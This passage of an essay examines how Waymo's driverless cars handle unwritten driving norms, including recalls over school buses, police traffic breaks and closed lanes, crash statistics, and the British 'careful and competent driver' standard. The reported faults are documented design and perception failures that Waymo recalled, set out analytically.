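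Ludwick's example was almost the same as the stopped van. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. If a delivery truck has stopped in the lane, a human driver will go around it, and Waymo's cars now do too.

A commercial self-driving car can therefore make this justified deviation, but that does not show that it learned the norm from people. In a radio interview, WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said Waymo had intentionally made the cars more assertive, though it had not set out to make them bend rules. So the cars had not simply picked up the change from the traffic around them. Bindley described it as a change in programming, which could mean new code or retraining on different examples, and it is unclear from either account which it was.

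Some of the reported behaviour is harder to defend. In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make a U-turn despite a sign prohibiting it. Another Waymo reportedly changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a third began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

These may be side effects of making the cars more assertive. But a car could also make an illegal U-turn because it failed to detect the sign. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents, and it is not known whether the cars had learned this behaviour or engineers had programmed it.

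The officers in San Bruno pulled the car over but could not ticket it, because California law did not yet allow them to cite a driverless car. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised that the company would look into it. A ticket might teach one human driver a lesson, but any lesson from this stop had to reach the company, which could then change every car in its fleet.

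Bindley also spoke to a San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe. Waymo says it designs its cars to make full stops. The resident did not want to wait behind a Waymo that stopped completely on an empty street, but she did not entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. Her reaction suggests that people may object to a machine breaking a rule even when they would accept it from a driver whose judgement they trust.

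### A courtesy that overrode a duty

American drivers who have stopped for a school bus must normally wait until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds away. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, explains this error unusually clearly.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which is normally courteous. It then changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The designed courtesy had caused no such problem before the change. The report does not specify whether the new prediction method was learned.

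Police issued 12 citations, and Waymo reported no collisions. Before deciding to recall the software, the company's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

The new software was supposed to stop the cars from putting the courtesy first. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether it had worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the software.

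### Trying to pass the police

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 so that people could clear debris from the road, which officers call a traffic break. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless Waymo approached the stopped traffic, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo returned to its lane. It had also driven briefly on the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

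Human drivers can usually work out what to do at a traffic break even if they have never heard of one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering one soon after moving to California. He was confused, but when he saw a police car swerving across the lanes with its lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind it. Hogan argues that driving involves social behaviour as well as rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

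Waymo had wanted its cars to go round a stationary delivery truck, but patrol cars at a police line have stopped for a different reason. A car that had learned to pass whenever it found a gap would rightly pass the truck but would also drive through a police line. In this incident, the car may instead have failed to recognise the patrol cars. Potter gives no cause, so it is not known whether the behaviour was learned or programmed.

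### Closed lanes and the California ban

The following week, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Hogan writes that regulators cited the traffic break among other incidents, but Rivers and Claims Journal both report that California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

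NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes earlier failures of the same kind in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) covers events in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Reported entries into closed lanes or construction zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving and improved the cars' response to closures |
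| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled and updated 3,871 cars in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway trips after California's ban |

In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and in May they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said that in May the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The report does not specify whether engineers had set the original priorities by hand or the system had learned them.

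The school-bus failure also involved the wrong priority. Giving more priority to keeping traffic moving would help a car pass a delivery truck, but it could also make the car more likely to ignore a police line or a row of cones. A car needs to recognise what the cones or the flashing lights mean to get all of these cases right.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for these and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. In one collision, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver who had stopped for an officer would normally keep waiting if a lorry passed between them. It is not known whether the car's response was learned or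 programmed. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

### What the crash figures leave out

These incidents involve a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported that November. The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Insurance records broadly support these findings. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document, cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury, though the study used data Waymo had provided.

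A fleet can have this record and still lack some of the norms of good driving. Waymo reported no collisions from the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, so they did not count toward its crash rate.

Eleven incidents without an injury are also weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. Suppose that one entry in five would injure somebody. The probability that 11 entries in a row injured nobody would still be

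0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Road workers depend on drivers to stay out of closed lanes every time, and a crash rate that averages over millions of ordinary miles can hide a serious risk to them.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Ordinary crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An 82% reduction leaves Waymo's cars with 18% of the human rate, which makes them much safer than careful, sober drivers if those drivers have half the average rate, but less safe if they have a tenth of it.

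### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must be satisfied that a car can drive itself "safely and legally" before it may do so on public roads. The Act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. According to the Department for Transport, the principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without such cars.

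A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same words. It requires automated driving to be at least as safe as that of "a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026, the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

This standard does not excuse tailgating on the grounds that other drivers do it, whereas a score for similarity to recorded drivers could. But somebody still has to decide what a careful and competent driver would do, and neither the department's call for evidence nor its public workshops produced a clear definition. People found it easier to list behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and understanding hand signals.

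The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver. For automated lane keeping, it treats such a driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for self-driving cars. Examiners already judge whether a departure from a rule was dangerous, trivial or sensible without a complete written list of cases.

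The department considered a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one, partly because small British trials would not produce enough data to show whether a car had met the target. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to let a car onto the road.

According to the Department for Transport's summary of responses in *Automated vehicles* (2026), some of the 80 respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought any comparison with human drivers was unambitious, because people expect far more of trains and aircraft. Another respondent warned that a higher standard could provoke aggressive driving from people stuck behind overcautious cars. Waymo made its cars more assertive for a similar reason.

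### What happens to justified deviations

The department published ten draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. Several concern unwritten norms. Under Principle 5, cars should behave in ways that other road users can understand. Under Principle 8, they should detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, which would cover both the traffic break and the officer at the junction.

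Principle 1 is that self-driving cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits and road markings. It lists no exceptions for justified deviations, but some of the written rules already include them. The Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so passing the van would be legal in Britain.

Other cases are less settled. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commissions, the public bodies whose work led to the Act, asked whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, for example to let an emergency vehicle pass, or exceed the speed limit. Principle 1 of the draft counts against both, but Principle 3 calls for "contextually appropriate action" to avoid or minimise harm. The draft does not rank the principles, and the minister must have particular regard to all ten, which leaves room for judgement.

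Under Principle 10, human driving data used to judge whether a car is safe should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". This would keep drunk drivers and habitual speeders out of the comparison. But the draft does not explain whether to exclude only drivers who often break rules or every recording in which anyone breaks one.

Suppose 100 drivers are each on a narrow street with an ambulance behind them. Of these, 70 check for pedestrians and slowly mount the kerb to let it through, 10 mount the kerb without looking, and 20 stay put and block it. If an analyst removes every recording of a driver who mounted the kerb, only the 20 remain. A comparison driver based on those recordings always blocks the ambulance, so a self-driving car that checks for pedestrians and slowly mounts the kerb, as most of the drivers did, looks abnormal.

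The analyst could instead choose drivers with good records and keep everything they did. Most of the 70 would probably stay in the data, and more of the reckless ten would drop out. This takes more work, because someone has to decide which drivers have good records.

Both filters would miss bad habits that break no rule, such as never letting anyone merge. Having examiners judge the recorded breaches, much as Sun and colleagues did with annotators, would better separate justified deviations from bad habits.

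Principle 10 concerns the evidence for a car's safety, not its training data. If developers applied the stricter filter to training data too, a cloned policy would have no examples of a driver making way for the ambulance, and a constraint-inference method might infer that mounting the kerb is always forbidden.

### Turning the standard into a simulated driver

Waymo has tried to make the standard measurable by building a simulated human driver to compare with its cars. An early version, called NIEON, represents a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) took reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to react to the danger with either Waymo's system or NIEON. Waymo's system prevented a collision in 12 of the 16 simulated conflicts, and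 NIEON did so in 10.

A difference of two is small, but in every case Waymo's system also reduced the risk of serious injury more than NIEON did. Scanlon and colleagues note that no real driver is always as attentive as NIEON, so it is a demanding benchmark in that respect.

In 2026, Waymo introduced a more detailed model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) presents it as a benchmark for how a careful and competent driver avoids collisions. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains how the underlying model works.

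The simulated driver continually predicts what other vehicles will do, and by default expects them to follow norms such as staying in their lane. It prefers futures in which it keeps its speed, stays in its lane, and avoids harsh braking and crashes. When events make those outcomes less likely, a measure of surprise builds up. Once it passes a threshold, the driver compares possible manoeuvres and chooses the one with the best expected result.

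In one simulation, the car ahead began to brake hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds. The model's reaction times across many such simulations were close to those in studies of human drivers.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it reproduced human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without further changes. It also reproduced human failures. When an oncoming car veered towards the driver at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed 82% of the time. This fell to 52% when the model evaluated ten times as many manoeuvres. Its prediction that the other car would return to its own lane contributed to these crashes, so relying on a norm that helps in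 ordinary traffic did harm once the other driver had broken it.

A realistic model of how people drive is useful, but the legal standard is a careful and competent driver, who is supposed to be better than average. The researchers could make the model drive better or worse by changing how many manoeuvres it considers. Somebody has to choose that number, and fitting the model to ordinary drivers does not determine how well a driver must perform to count as competent.

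The tests also cover only a small part of good driving. They measure how a driver responds when somebody else causes an emergency, but at the traffic break and the closed lanes, the Waymo itself created the danger. Waymo describes ReD as fully automated, with no need for hand-coded rules, and suggests that researchers could extend it to other interactions between road users. But in the published tests, Schumann and colleagues chose by hand which norms the simulated driver would expect others to follow in each scenario. To use such a model at a police line, its designers would first have to decide what a competent driver does there.
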